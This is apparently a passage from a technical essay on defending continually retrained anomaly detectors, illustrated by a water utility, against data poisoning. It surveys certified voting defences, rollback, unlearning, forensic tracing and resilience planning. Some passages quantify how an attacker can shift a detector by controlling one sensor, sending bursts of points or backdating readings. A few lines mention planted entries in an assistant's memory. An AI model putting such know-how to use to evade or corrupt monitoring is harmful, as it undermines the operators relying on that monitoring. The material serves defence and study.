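$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \int_n^{n+i} \frac{dx}{x} = \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

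With $n = 1{,}000$, the attacker needs at least 1,718 points to move the centroid by one radius, 6,389 for two and 19,086 for three. The number grows exponentially with distance because each new point moves the centroid less than the one before. The same is true of genuine new points, so after a few years a detector that never discards old points hardly adapts.

A detector that has to follow drift must forget. If it keeps a fixed window of $n$ points, every attack point moves the centroid by $1/n$, however long the attack has lasted, and

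$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

The attacker now needs 3,000 points to move the detector's center three radii, instead of 19,086. This formula is exact when the detector discards an average point to make room for the new one. Kloft and Laskov found that the attacker also advances at a steady rate when the detector discards the oldest point, a random point or the one nearest to the new point. In their tests on real web traffic, the detector kept a window of 250 requests and the attacker controlled everything it learned from. The attacker never needed to replace more than 35% of the window to get an attack accepted.

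Both formulas assume that nobody else is sending data. In practice genuine points keep arriving, and they pull the centroid back. Let attackers supply a share $v$ of the points, mixed at random among genuine ones whose average stays at the original centre. An attack point moves the centroid outwards by $1/n$, and a genuine one moves it back by $D/n$ on average, so the expected position changes according to

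$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{v}{n} - \frac{(1-v)\,E(D_i)}{n},$$

where $i$ now counts all points, false and genuine. The two movements cancel when

$$D = \frac{v}{1-v},$$

and the expected shift never exceeds this value. With $v = 5\%$ the limit is 0.053 radii, even if the attack continues for ever. The window size affects only the speed. With $n = 1{,}000$, the centroid covers half that distance after about 730 points.

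Whether 0.053 radii is small enough depends on how far the attacks lie outside the boundary. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 classes of attack on web servers and found them between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside it. An attacker would therefore need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, which agrees well with the theory. The margin can still be thin, since an attacker with 5% of the traffic stops just short of the nearest attack.

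As the centroid moves, moreover, some genuine points fall outside the radius and the detector stops learning from them, which raises the attacker's effective share. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false-alarm rate and, if it exceeds a cap $\alpha$, stop learning and reload a safe state. The limit then becomes

$$\frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $v = 5\%$ and the 0.5% cap they found workable, this is 0.058 radii, which uses up the remaining margin. They suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it, to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

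Advocates of continued learning favour it because data drifts, so a fixed genuine average is an awkward assumption for them. If the genuine average instead moves away from the attack by $s$ radii per point, the same balance of forces implies that the gap between it and the centroid settles at $(v+ns)/(1-v)$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and a drift of a tenth of a radius per thousand points, the gap is 0.158 radii, compared with 0.053 without drift. A shorter window reduces the part of the gap caused by drift but makes the centroid noisier.

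The meaning of $v$ also needs care in a plant. On a web server, an attacker's requests are mixed with everyone else's. At the water utility, each data point is a list of readings from all the sensors, so an intruder who controls one sensor alters every list, which makes $v$ 100% and means no limit applies. At one list a minute and a window of 1,000, the intruder could move the centroid by one radius in about 17 hours, though only by changing that sensor's entry. Bursts cause a similar problem. An intruder active for a day and a half supplies only 5% of a month's data but sends 2,160 points in a row, and the fixed-window formula then allows a shift of more than two radii. The limit therefore suits a detector that draws on many independent sources, such as household meters, better than one that watches a single plant.

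### Votes among separately trained models

The centroid is much simpler than the neural networks in most current detectors. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a certificate that applies to any kind of classifier, because it depends only on which data each model is trained on. The method divides the training samples into $k$ groups, trains a separate model on each group, and returns the answer with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a group based only on the sample's contents, so adding one sample cannot move the others. Inserting or deleting one sample can therefore affect only one model, and so only one vote.

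Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 that a set of readings is normal. Each corrupted model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead of 26 by two. Thirteen corrupted models would produce a tie. If the rule for ties favours "normal", the answer is therefore certain to survive any 13 insertions or deletions, and if it favours "alarm", any 12. In general, the number is

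$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_{\text{winner}} - N_{\text{runner-up}} - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Changing an existing sample counts as a deletion and an insertion, so an attacker could alter only six samples without exceeding the 13.

The certificate requires training to be exactly repeatable, with the data in a fixed order and fixed random seeds. The models must also share nothing derived from the whole data set. Levine and Feizi had to correct a standard training program that scaled each group's images using statistics calculated from all the images, so one poisoned image could have affected every model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger does not work without poisoned training data.

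Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, Levine and Feizi reached 70.16% accuracy with 50 models. At least half the test images had correct answers that were certain to survive nine insertions or deletions in the training data. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the guaranteed number of changes fell to five, because poorly trained models disagree more. On German traffic signs, 50 models gave 89.20% accuracy and a guarantee against 20 changes. Handwritten digits are easy enough to learn from small groups of images that 1,200 models gave 95.85% accuracy and a guarantee against 448 changes.

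Better voting schemes may not improve these numbers by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any learner can withstand. If the conjecture is true and the models learn from as little data as possible, partitioning and voting come within a constant factor of that limit.

A certificate of 13 changes is too small to be useful to the utility. At one reading a minute, or about 43,000 a month, an intruder who falsifies a sensor for an hour alters 60 readings, which count as 120 changes. The formula would scatter those 60 readings across most of the 50 groups. Grouping the data by time makes more sense, because an intruder in a plant tends to corrupt a continuous stretch of time.

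### One model for each month

In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measure an attack by its earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last. They place no limit on the number of poisoned samples. In their method, temporal aggregation, engineers train one new model in each period, and the latest $k$ models vote.

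If each model learns from a single month, an attack that began $\tau$ months ago can have reached only the latest $\tau$ models. The answer is safe if the older models' votes outweigh anything those $\tau$ models could do:

$$N_{\text{winner}}^{\text{older}} > N_{\text{rival}}^{\text{older}} + \tau .$$

When 24 monthly models agree unanimously, an attack that began up to 11 months ago cannot have changed the answer. The same count works when the data may already be poisoned. Suppose 20 models vote "normal" and the four oldest vote "alarm". An attack that began within the last seven months could have changed at most seven votes, so "normal" would still have won by at least 13 to 11 without the attack. If poisoning caused the verdict, the attack must have begun at least eight months ago, which helps investigators decide how far back to look.

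Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, the answers for a "sizable share" of the test headlines were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The loss of accuracy was small, although the task is hard and a single model trained on the latest month scored only 54.09%. Training takes little extra computation, because each month adds one model and the earlier ones remain usable. All 24 must run in service, but they can share most of their computation if they differ only in their last layer. The shared part then needs separate protection, because the proof of safety does not cover the data used to train it.

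The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot set the dates on the data. An intruder who can write to the historian could backdate false readings so that they reach every model. The utility could store a cryptographic hash of each month's readings as soon as the month ends, which would let it detect later changes.

Delay is a more serious drawback. When the housing estate opens, only one new model a month learns the new night-time flow and the older ones keep voting for an alarm, so it takes 13 months for a majority of the 24 to learn it. An annual release with a three-month approval process would include the same change within three to 15 months, so this form of continued learning may adapt no faster than the frozen model it should improve on. The vote treats real and poisoned changes identically, so any setting that accepts real changes sooner also accepts poisoned ones sooner. Weekly models,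 for example, would cut the delay to 13 weeks, but a unanimous vote would then be safe only from attacks that began within the last 11 weeks.

Including older training data can make a model less accurate. In the headline data, extending the training period from the latest month to the latest twelve months lowered accuracy for world news from 59.00% to 25.56%, but raised it for travel from 52.30% to 62.26%. A utility might similarly want a short training window for demand and a long one for rare pump faults, which a single window cannot provide.

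### Attackers who react to the learner

Most researchers who study certificates assume that an attacker corrupts the data set once, before training. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who watches the model update and chooses each false point in response. This makes little difference to the voting schemes, because their certificates cover any set of changes of the stated size, however the attacker chose them. It matters more for a single model that updates continuously, because each update builds on parameters that earlier poisoning may have shifted. Kloft and Laskov had already studied an attacker who reacts in this way, but only against a centroid, while Bose and colleagues offer a general method.

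They assume that each incoming point is poisoned with a fixed probability, and they bound the model's average loss over the long run. Let $\theta$ be the current parameters, $\ell(\theta)$ the loss they cause, $z$ the attacker's chosen point and $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update. For any function $\lambda$ that the analyst picks, the long-run average loss is at most

$$B = \sup_{\theta,\,z} \Bigl\{ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda(\theta')\bigr] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta) \Bigr\}.$$

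By the definition of $B$, the loss at each step is at most $B$ plus the current value of $\lambda$ minus its expected next value. Adding these inequalities over many steps cancels every value of $\lambda$ except the first and last. As long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, the contribution of these two values to the average shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

For the centroid detector, where the loss is the shift $D$ and $\lambda(D) = nD/(1-v)$, the formula gives $B = v/(1-v)$, the limit that Kloft and Laskov found. Finding a $\lambda$ that gives a useful bound is harder for a more complicated model. Bose and colleagues found one for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a weighted sum of the inputs. They tested classifiers on image data with 1–5% of the points poisoned, and the losses from three kinds of attack stayed below the calculated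 bounds. The bounds also varied greatly with the learning rate and the strength of the penalty on large parameters, so an operator could use them to choose safer settings before the model enters service.

Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work, and their method assumes that genuine data come from a fixed distribution. Their certificate therefore does not cover the utility's autoencoder, which is a deep learning model and retrains because its data change. A bound on average loss also allows short failures. A detector that misses everything on one day in a hundred and nothing on the others has an average loss of only 1%, but that one day is enough for an intruder who can choose when to act.

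## The case for planning the model's recovery

Attackers can craft readings that get past a frozen detector, and a certificate covers only attacks up to a stated size. A third group concludes that some attacks will succeed whatever the operator does. This group would decide in advance how staff will get back to a model they can trust, how long that should take and what it may cost.

Suppose the utility has an incident like the earlier one every two years, in which a poisoned detector went unnoticed for six days and took four more to replace. At 320 point-days per incident, the utility loses 160 point-days a year. A defence that stops half of all attacks would save 80 of those, and so would halving both the time to notice and the time to repair. But quick recovery also helps after a broken sensor, a faulty update from the supplier or a programming error in the training software, while the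 defence works only against the attacks its designers had in mind. Attackers can also design around a defence, as Tramèr and colleagues did 13 times, but doing so does not alter an old copy of the model in offline storage.

Recovery needs planning because most repairs depend on something the operator stored before the attack. If the training software overwrites the old parameters every night, the operator cannot roll back to them after an attack.

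### An incident at the water utility

Suppose the utility's detector now updates every night on the day's readings, and the software saves a copy of the detector each Sunday. On a Wednesday, a technician finds water pouring from a reservoir's overflow pipe while the level sensor reads 60% full. The sensor may be broken, but the detector has raised no alarm, even though the utility bought it to flag levels that do not fit the flows.

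The shift supervisor withdraws the detector and relies on the fixed alarm limits and extra visits to the tanks. On the earlier figures, this is the better choice once the supervisor thinks the detector is more likely than not to be faulty. Staff can decide faster if managers have already agreed what counts as enough evidence. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to define the triggers for rolling back an AI component. The utility's trigger might be a single missed fault of a type the detector caught in its acceptance tests.

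Muting the detector's alarms does not stop the nightly training job, so somebody has to switch the job off separately. Somebody also has to stop the routine that deletes old copies to save space, because it may delete the one the utility needs.

Next, engineers copy the current model, its threshold and settings, the training data and the access logs to storage that the plant network cannot write to. Megas and colleagues give top priority to recording which version of the data trained a model, when, and with what settings. An autoencoder gives the same result for the same readings, so engineers can reproduce its failure later. A language-model assistant may respond differently to the same input. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that variable outputs make AI incidents hard to reproduce, so engineers should also save the assistant's memory, the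 documents it retrieved and the exact wording of each exchange.

Retraining the detector at once, as engineers would for drift, would be a mistake here. If the level sensor has been sending false readings for 20 days, 20 of the latest 30 days of data are poisoned. Retraining in place could also destroy the parameters that investigators need. An attacker may even cause errors to provoke retraining. Prompt retraining makes sense when an independent measurement confirms the strange readings, for instance when a technician with a portable meter finds that the housing estate does draw that much water at night.

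### Dating the first corruption

To find out when the model went wrong, engineers can replay Wednesday's readings through each stored copy. Suppose the alarm threshold is 10 and the copies give these reconstruction errors:

| Age of copy (days) | 38 | 31 | 24 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.1 | 14.0 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

Every copy except the newest would have raised the alarm, so an engineer who looked only at alarms would reinstall the 10-day-old copy. But the errors first drop between the 24-day-old and 17-day-old copies, so the corruption probably began in that week. If the flow meters are sound, the balance between flow and level can narrow the date further. Suppose it shows that the sensor began to deviate from the true level 20 days ago. The 10-day-old copy would then have learned from ten days of false readings.

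Access logs may point to an earlier date. If the intruder first logged in 26 days ago, a cautious team would go back to the 31-day-old copy, because the intruder could have falsified something else first. Errors in the replay can fall because the plant has changed, and the replay shows only whether a copy would have caught this particular event. It would not reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

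### How many versions to keep

Let $D$ be the number of days between the first corruption and its detection, and $\Delta$ the interval between stored copies. The age $a$ of the newest clean copy at detection satisfies

$$D \le a < D + \Delta .$$

If the utility saves a copy of the model every week and corruption began 20 days before detection, a rollback discards between 20 and 27 days of learning. To be sure of still having a clean copy, the utility must keep at least $\lceil D/\Delta \rceil + 1$ copies, where $D$ is the time from corruption to detection, $\Delta$ is the time between copies, and the brackets mean rounding up.

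| Interval between copies | Learning discarded when $D = 20$ | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 20–21 days | 21 |
| One week | 20–27 days | 4 |
| 30 days | 20–50 days | 2 |

Once copies are weekly, detecting the attack faster is worth more than copying more often. Switching to daily copies would save at most six days, while noticing the attack ten days sooner would save ten.

Nobody knows $D$ in advance. A utility that keeps four weekly copies has no clean one left after a 40-day attack. Operators of ordinary backups commonly thin out copies as they age, for example by keeping daily copies for a week, weekly copies for two months and monthly copies for two years, about 39 in all. Storage is rarely the obstacle for a model of this size, and even the raw data are small. Five hundred sensors that each record an eight-byte number once a minute produce about two gigabytes a year. At least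 some copies should be on storage that nobody can alter from the plant or the training machines, since an intruder who can rewrite the copies can also poison the recovery.

Rolling back the model discards what it learned over the past 24 days, but it doesn't delete the sensor readings from that period. If the historian still holds them, engineers can later train the restored model on the readings they have verified. They can't remove only the false level readings, because the autoencoder takes all the sensors together as one list. They must either leave out the affected days or replace the false levels with values calculated from the flow meters.

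Advocates of recovery would usually roll back first and do the slower repair afterwards. Suppose the old copy, being out of date, catches 86% of events instead of 90%, while a full repair takes ten days. Relying on the fixed limits for all ten days costs $10 \times 20 = 200$ point-days. Reinstalling the old copy after two days costs

$$2 \times 20 + 8 \times 4 = 72 \text{ point-days}.$$

The same poisoned data will corrupt the old copy too if nothing else changes, so nightly learning has to stay off until the utility has removed the intruder and repaired or replaced the sensor. The old copy is also as vulnerable to evasion as before.

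### Retraining everything, or only part

The most thorough repair is to remove the false data and train a new model from scratch. This requires the full training data, the original settings and a reliable way to identify the false data. Training a small autoencoder may take only hours, so most of the delay would come from cleaning the data and testing the result. Training a large language model can take weeks and cost a great deal, and much of the research into cheaper repairs aims to avoid retraining from scratch.

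That research belongs to the study of unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data without full retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) introduced one of the best-known methods, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), mainly so that companies could honour people's requests to delete their data. Engineers divide the data into shards, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers, as in Levine and Feizi's voting scheme. To remove a record, they retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

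Slicing reduces the retraining needed within a shard. Suppose a shard holds four weeks of readings. The software trains on week one and saves the result, then trains on weeks one and two and saves again, and so on. If week three turns out to be false, engineers reload the copy saved after week two and train it on weeks one, two and four. With equal numbers of passes at each stage, this takes half the work of retraining the shard from the start without week three. On two fairly simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues removed records 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as by retraining from scratch. For image classification on the much larger ImageNet collection, removal was 1.36 times as fast.

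Bourtoule and colleagues had scattered deletion requests in mind, whereas one attacker may leave many false records. If the poison lies within 3 of 20 equal shards, engineers retrain 15% of the system. If 60 poisoned records fall at random among the 20 shards, the expected share of shards with at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{60} \approx 0.95 ,$$

so they must retrain about 19 of the 20, and sharding has saved almost nothing. Levine and Feizi's scheme has the same drawback, because its formula also scatters the records.

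Shards should therefore match the likely limits of an attack. An intruder who controls the historian for a fortnight can falsify every district's readings for that fortnight only, so sharding by time would contain the damage. Wang and Feizi's monthly models already do this. An intruder who controls one district's sensors all year would affect every monthly shard, so sharding by district would be better. An operator who fears both attacks can shard by district and time together. Four districts and five periods give 20 shards, of which a year-long attack on one district affects five and an attack on all districts in one period affects four. If the 20 shards were divided by time alone, the shorter attack would still affect four, but the year-long one would affect all 20.

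Each model in such a grid gets data from only one district for part of the year, so it may never learn that a pump in one district normally lowers the pressure in the next. The utility bought the detector to learn this kind of relationship.

### Tracing the poison from a bad output

So far the engineers have known which readings were false because the technician found the overflow and the balance equation gave a date. Often they will have only the model's bad output. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) describes a method for tracing that output back to the training data that caused it.

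Their software groups the training samples by how each one affects the model's parameters. It then makes the model unlearn one group and checks whether the mistake has become less likely. If it hasn't, the software rules out that group as the cause. It divides the remaining samples again and repeats the test until it can rule out no more. The method works because clean samples generally train the model toward the right answer, so removing them does not weaken the attack.

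Shan and colleagues tested their method for finding poisoned samples against six kinds of poisoning on image and malware classifiers. It found over 96.8% of the poisoned samples, and over 98.4% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. At exactly those rates, a search for 1,000 poisoned samples would find 968, miss 32 and wrongly flag about 16 clean ones. Losing 16 clean samples hardly matters, but the 32 missed might be enough for a weak form of the attack to persist. The method also worked against four countermeasures designed to defeat it.

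The method would mainly help the utility date the attack. If the samples it identifies all come from one sensor after a certain day, investigators know where and when to look. But the tests used labelled data, which the utility's detector doesn't have, so its engineers would have to adapt the method, perhaps by identifying which readings lowered the reconstruction error for Wednesday's event. If that event was an evasion rather than the result of poisoning, no training data caused it.

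### Approximate unlearning

Once engineers know which records to remove, they can also try to correct the trained model directly. Training ends close to a point where the total loss is at a minimum, which means that the pulls of all the records on the parameters balance. Taking some records away upsets the balance, and calculus gives an estimate of where the new minimum lies. If $\theta$ is the current set of parameters, $R$ the removed records, $\nabla \ell(\theta; z)$ the slope of the loss on record $z$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data, the corrected parameters are

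$$\theta' = \theta + H^{-1} \sum_{z \in R} \nabla \ell(\theta; z).$$

The formula is exact when the model is a simple average and the loss is half the squared error. Suppose that of 1,000 recorded night flows, 990 are 40 cubic metres an hour and 10 are false readings of 400. The average is 43.6. The slope of the loss for each false reading is $43.6 - 400 = -356.4$, and the ten slopes add up to $-3{,}564$. $H$ is 990, so the correction is $-3.6$ and the average returns to 40. The engineers do not have to reprocess the 990 correct readings.

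For a neural network the loss has a more complicated shape, and the estimate becomes worse as the correction grows. The matrix for a model with a million parameters also contains a trillion second derivatives, so software has to approximate them. Guo and colleagues, in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020), add random noise in training to hide the remaining error. This lets them prove that the corrected model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without the removed records, but the proof covers only linear models and not deep networks.

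If an attacker has planted text in a language-model assistant's memory, staff can delete the entry without changing the model's parameters. But the assistant may have written new notes based on that entry, so each note needs a record of the material used to write it. Without these records, staff cannot tell which notes to delete, and it is safer to restore the whole memory from a backup made before the first planted entry.

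### Recovering a model that several utilities share

In federated learning, the central server never sees the utilities' data, so it cannot retrain the model by itself. It could have every honest site repeat the training, but that takes a lot of computing, and some sites may no longer have their old data. FedRecover, which Cao and colleagues published in 2023, lets the server estimate most of the model updates the sites would have sent.

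During normal training, the server stores the shared model and each site's update in every round. When investigators identify a compromised site, the server drops it, returns to an initial model and runs the rounds again with the honest sites only. The shared model now takes a different path, so the stored updates no longer fit exactly. The server adjusts each one according to how far the new model $\hat{w}$ is from the old model $w$ in the same round:

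$$\hat{g} \approx g + H(\hat{w} - w),$$

where $g$ is the site's stored update, $\hat{g}$ the estimated one, and $H$ an estimate of how quickly the update changes with the model. For a single parameter, if the stored update was 2 when the parameter was 5, and $H$ is 0.5, the estimate at a parameter of 4 is $2 + 0.5 \times (4 - 5) = 1.5$.

Small errors accumulate over the rounds, so the server requests exact updates from the sites at the start, at regular intervals, at the end and whenever an estimate looks abnormal. If only 100 of 1,000 rounds needed exact updates, the sites would do a tenth of the work. The server needs more storage, however. With ten sites, 1,000 rounds and a model of a million four-byte parameters, the updates alone take up 40 gigabytes. Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the recovered model is close to one trained without the compromised sites.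 The method works only if those sites have been identified, and the stored updates also need protection.

### Validation and return to service

Whichever repair they choose, the engineers should first test the repaired detector on the event that exposed the problem. If it still ignores Wednesday's readings, the repair has failed. If it raises the alarm, this shows only that it catches this one event, so the engineers still need to test it on the faults recorded at another company's works and check its false-alarm rate. Megas and colleagues recommend examining restored models and training data for residual poisoning, and confirming that accuracy and false-alarm rates are normal before declaring the system back to normal.

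The detector can then return to service through the same stages as an approved update. Nightly learning should resume last, because it reopens the route that the attacker used. The utility could reasonably keep the repaired detector frozen for months before deciding whether to let it learn again.

### Official guidance

The Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. After a simple incident, an organisation may only need to restore data from a backup, update software or replace credentials. A more complicated incident may require going back to older versions of the software, and the hardest cases require completely retraining the model, which is expensive. The profile also recommends regularly testing backups and earlier models for degradation, so that staff do not discover during an incident that none of them works.

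The draft divides its advice between organisations that protect their own AI systems ("Secure"), those that use AI for cyber defence ("Defend") and those that face attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). Most of the specific recovery advice, including rollback triggers and checks for residual poisoning, appears under "Defend". The corresponding entries under "Secure" mostly state that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The utility's detector falls under "Defend" when it looks for intrusions, but Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists power grids that use AI to balance loads as an example under "Secure". A grid operator who read only "Secure" would miss recovery advice that suits a load-balancing model just as well. The recovery entries also don't explain how to work out when a corruption happened or how many versions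 to keep.

Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft during 2026. As of November, the preliminary draft appears to be the latest version.

Work on incident response has moved further. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) announced the findings of a May workshop that more than 400 people attended. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the workshop report warns that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, last revised in April 2025, and to write related guidance on incidents that involve training data and models, but neither would help a utility that has an incident this winter.

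NIST is considering giving the updated guide one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse and malfunction. The utility's staff could not have known on Wednesday which part applied, because a poisoned detector and a badly drifted one both fail to raise an alarm. The first steps, withdrawing the component and preserving the evidence, therefore need to be the same in both parts.

Suppliers also complicate recovery, because they may hold the old versions and the training data. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to cover incident notifications and vendors' responsibilities, and stressed the need for detailed records of deployed models, data sources and outside dependencies. A utility that buys its detector should add to the contract a right to obtain earlier versions within a set number of hours, because a rollback that waits for legal approval from the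 supplier saves few point-days.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) covers how organisations share information, not how they repair a model. It describes how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities to the agency, with checklists of useful details, and what CISA may do with the reports. If twenty utilities run the same supplier's detector, a prompt report from one gives the other nineteen a chance to stop retraining and save old copies of the model before routine deletion removes the last clean one.

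## The case for relying on people and fallback systems

While engineers work out when a corruption began, clean the data and test a restored model, other staff have to keep the water safe without the model. A fourth group would put most of the effort into preparing for that work, arguing that every defence of the model has limits. A hardened detector resists the kinds of change its engineers trained it on, a certificate holds up to a stated number of false samples, and a rollback needs a copy older than the attack. The group expects that something will eventually happen outside those limits, and that the service will then depend on what operators and simpler equipment can do.

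Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, add that most defences of the time were tailored to a particular model, so their measured robustness could disappear when new training data changed the parameters. Certified voting schemes have since avoided part of this problem, but an operator who retrains a hardened model must still retest its robustness.

A fallback helps whether the component fails because of drift, poisoning or a supplier's faulty update. If the utility's fixed alarm limits caught 85% of events instead of 70%, the loss from an incident in which staff switched after one day would be 85 point-days instead of 220. But the fallback must not fail along with the component. Fixed limits that run on the detector's server and read the same sensors offer little protection against an intruder who controls either.

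### Hollnagel's four abilities

Resilience engineering studies how people and organisations keep complex systems working when events go beyond what was planned for. It grew out of dissatisfaction with conventional safety management in the early 2000s. In *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, calls a system resilient if it can adjust before, during or after an event, expected or not, and so sustain its required operations. He treats resilience as something an organisation does rather than a property it has, and traces it to four abilities: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate.

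In Hollnagel's view, an organisation that can only monitor and respond may survive for a time but is not really resilient. Even monitoring and responding are difficult with a learning component, because when there are no alarms, staff can't tell whether the detector has been poisoned or nothing has gone wrong. They therefore have to monitor the detector as well as the plant. Suppose they feed it five simulated faults every week and investigate if it misses two or more. A healthy detector that catches 90% of faults would prompt an investigation in about 8% of weeks, or about four times a year, while one that catches only 50% would prompt an investigation in 81% of weeks. Staff would still miss poisoning that hides a single kind of attack unless the simulated faults included that kind.

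How fast staff respond to a faulty detector depends on who has the authority to withdraw it. A night supervisor who must first phone a manager or the supplier may leave it in service until morning. Withdrawing a detector needlessly does less harm than leaving a faulty one running, so the utility could let any supervisor withdraw a detector at once but require an engineer's approval to put it back.

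Hollnagel uses "learning" to mean that experience changes what the organisation looks for and how it reacts. Monthly retraining alone does not achieve this, because the model's parameters may change while staff watch the same screens and follow the same procedures. The utility might learn from the reservoir overflow, for example, by adding a weekly comparison of flows and levels that does not involve the detector.

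Anticipation means preparing for an event before it happens, such as scheduling extra tank visits for the month when a new housing estate opens. Hollnagel accepts that the prediction may be wrong and the effort wasted. In its most developed form, anticipation also covers the effects of the organisation's own changes. For example, if the detector performs well for a year, managers may cut the inspections that would reveal its next failure.

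### Graceful extensibility

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, distinguished four meanings of the word "resilience" in *Four concepts for resilience* (2015). Each has a counterpart at the water utility.

| Meaning | What it involves | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to a stable state after a disruption | Engineers reinstall a known-good version |
| Robustness | Coping with greater stress | A hardened detector still flags altered readings |
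| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to meet a surprise beyond the plan | Borrowed technicians read tank levels by hand |
| Sustained adaptability | Remaining able to adapt as conditions change | Managers revise staffing, contracts and fallbacks over decades |

*Resilience Engineering*, a review of the field's first 20 years by Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), reports that Woods considers it misleading to call robustness resilience and sees the last two meanings as the field's real subject. The meanings can also conflict in practice. *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, from the Energy Academic Group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to replace. Similarly, a detector that needs long adversarial training and three months of approval may resist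 more attacks but take longer to replace after a successful one.

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) starts from the premise that every system has finite resources and can handle only a limited range of events. The edge of that range moves, and nobody knows exactly where it is. A brittle system collapses quickly once events push it past the edge. A system with graceful extensibility keeps going by bringing in new resources, responses, relationships and priorities, as a hospital emergency department does after a mass-casualty accident. Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than managers believe, partly because experienced staff make up for the weaknesses, and that managers who cannot see this work may cut the staff who do it.

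The main danger in this theory is saturation, the point at which current demands have used up the capacity to respond to new ones. Suppose the utility has five technicians who work eight hours each, and ordinary work takes 28 of their 40 hours a day. Withdrawing the detector adds a half-hour visit to each of 20 tanks, which leaves

$$40 - 28 - 10 = 2 \text{ staff-hours a day}.$$

The fallback works, but a burst main that needs six hours of work would take up all the team's spare time. Borrowing two technicians from a neighbouring utility would raise that spare time to 18 hours. This arrangement could fail if both utilities used the same detector and a faulty update disabled it at both, because neither would then have technicians to spare.

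Woods identifies three patterns of breakdown. The first is decompensation, in which responses fall behind as problems multiply. For example, technicians might still be visiting yesterday's tanks when the main bursts. The second is groups working at cross-purposes. The utility's security team might want to leave a compromised sensor connected to watch the intruder, while the operations team wants to replace it immediately. The third is staying with an outdated approach despite growing evidence against it. Staff who have learned to trust the detector may explain away a technician's report of an overflowing reservoir.

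Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, tested the theory on the failed introduction of the V250, a high-speed train built for the Amsterdam–Brussels line. Service began on 9 December 2012. On 17 January the operators withdrew every train after one lost a base plate because of ice and others had repeated faults. They had already cancelled the older service on the route, so passengers had no ready substitute. The operators had signed a turnkey contract, which made the supplier responsible for design and construction and limited their ability to follow the work. A utility that buys a detector without rights to inspect or test it would have a similar problem.

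Moerman and colleagues sorted evidence from reports, videos and internal memos into 176 items and compared them with the patterns the theory predicts. Most of the items matched, but the researchers chose a case they already knew to be a failure and did not compare it with a successful introduction. The study shows that the theory can describe a failure in detail, but it gives little reason to think the theory could have predicted this one.

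### NIST's goals for designed systems

NIST's guide *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) uses similar words to set four goals for systems that depend on computers: to anticipate adversity, withstand it, recover from it and adapt to change. Hollnagel and Woods study what people do when a design no longer fits events, whereas Ross and colleagues tell engineers what to build into the design, with particular attention to attackers who may already be inside the system.

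The water utility's preparation for an attack would include agreeing on what evidence justifies withdrawing the detector. To withstand an attack, the utility would run the fixed limits continuously on separate equipment, so that nobody has to start them in an emergency. It would recover by using stored versions of the model. In this guide, adaptation means modifying functions or their supporting capabilities to suit predicted changes in technology, operations or threats. Graceful extensibility also covers unpredicted events.

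The guide includes 14 techniques, among them redundancy, segmentation and checks that critical parts of the system remain uncorrupted. These checks are harder to apply to a component that keeps learning. Staff can compare a frozen model's cryptographic hash with the approved one every hour. If a model updates each night, normal updates also change its hash, so the comparison cannot distinguish them from poisoned ones.

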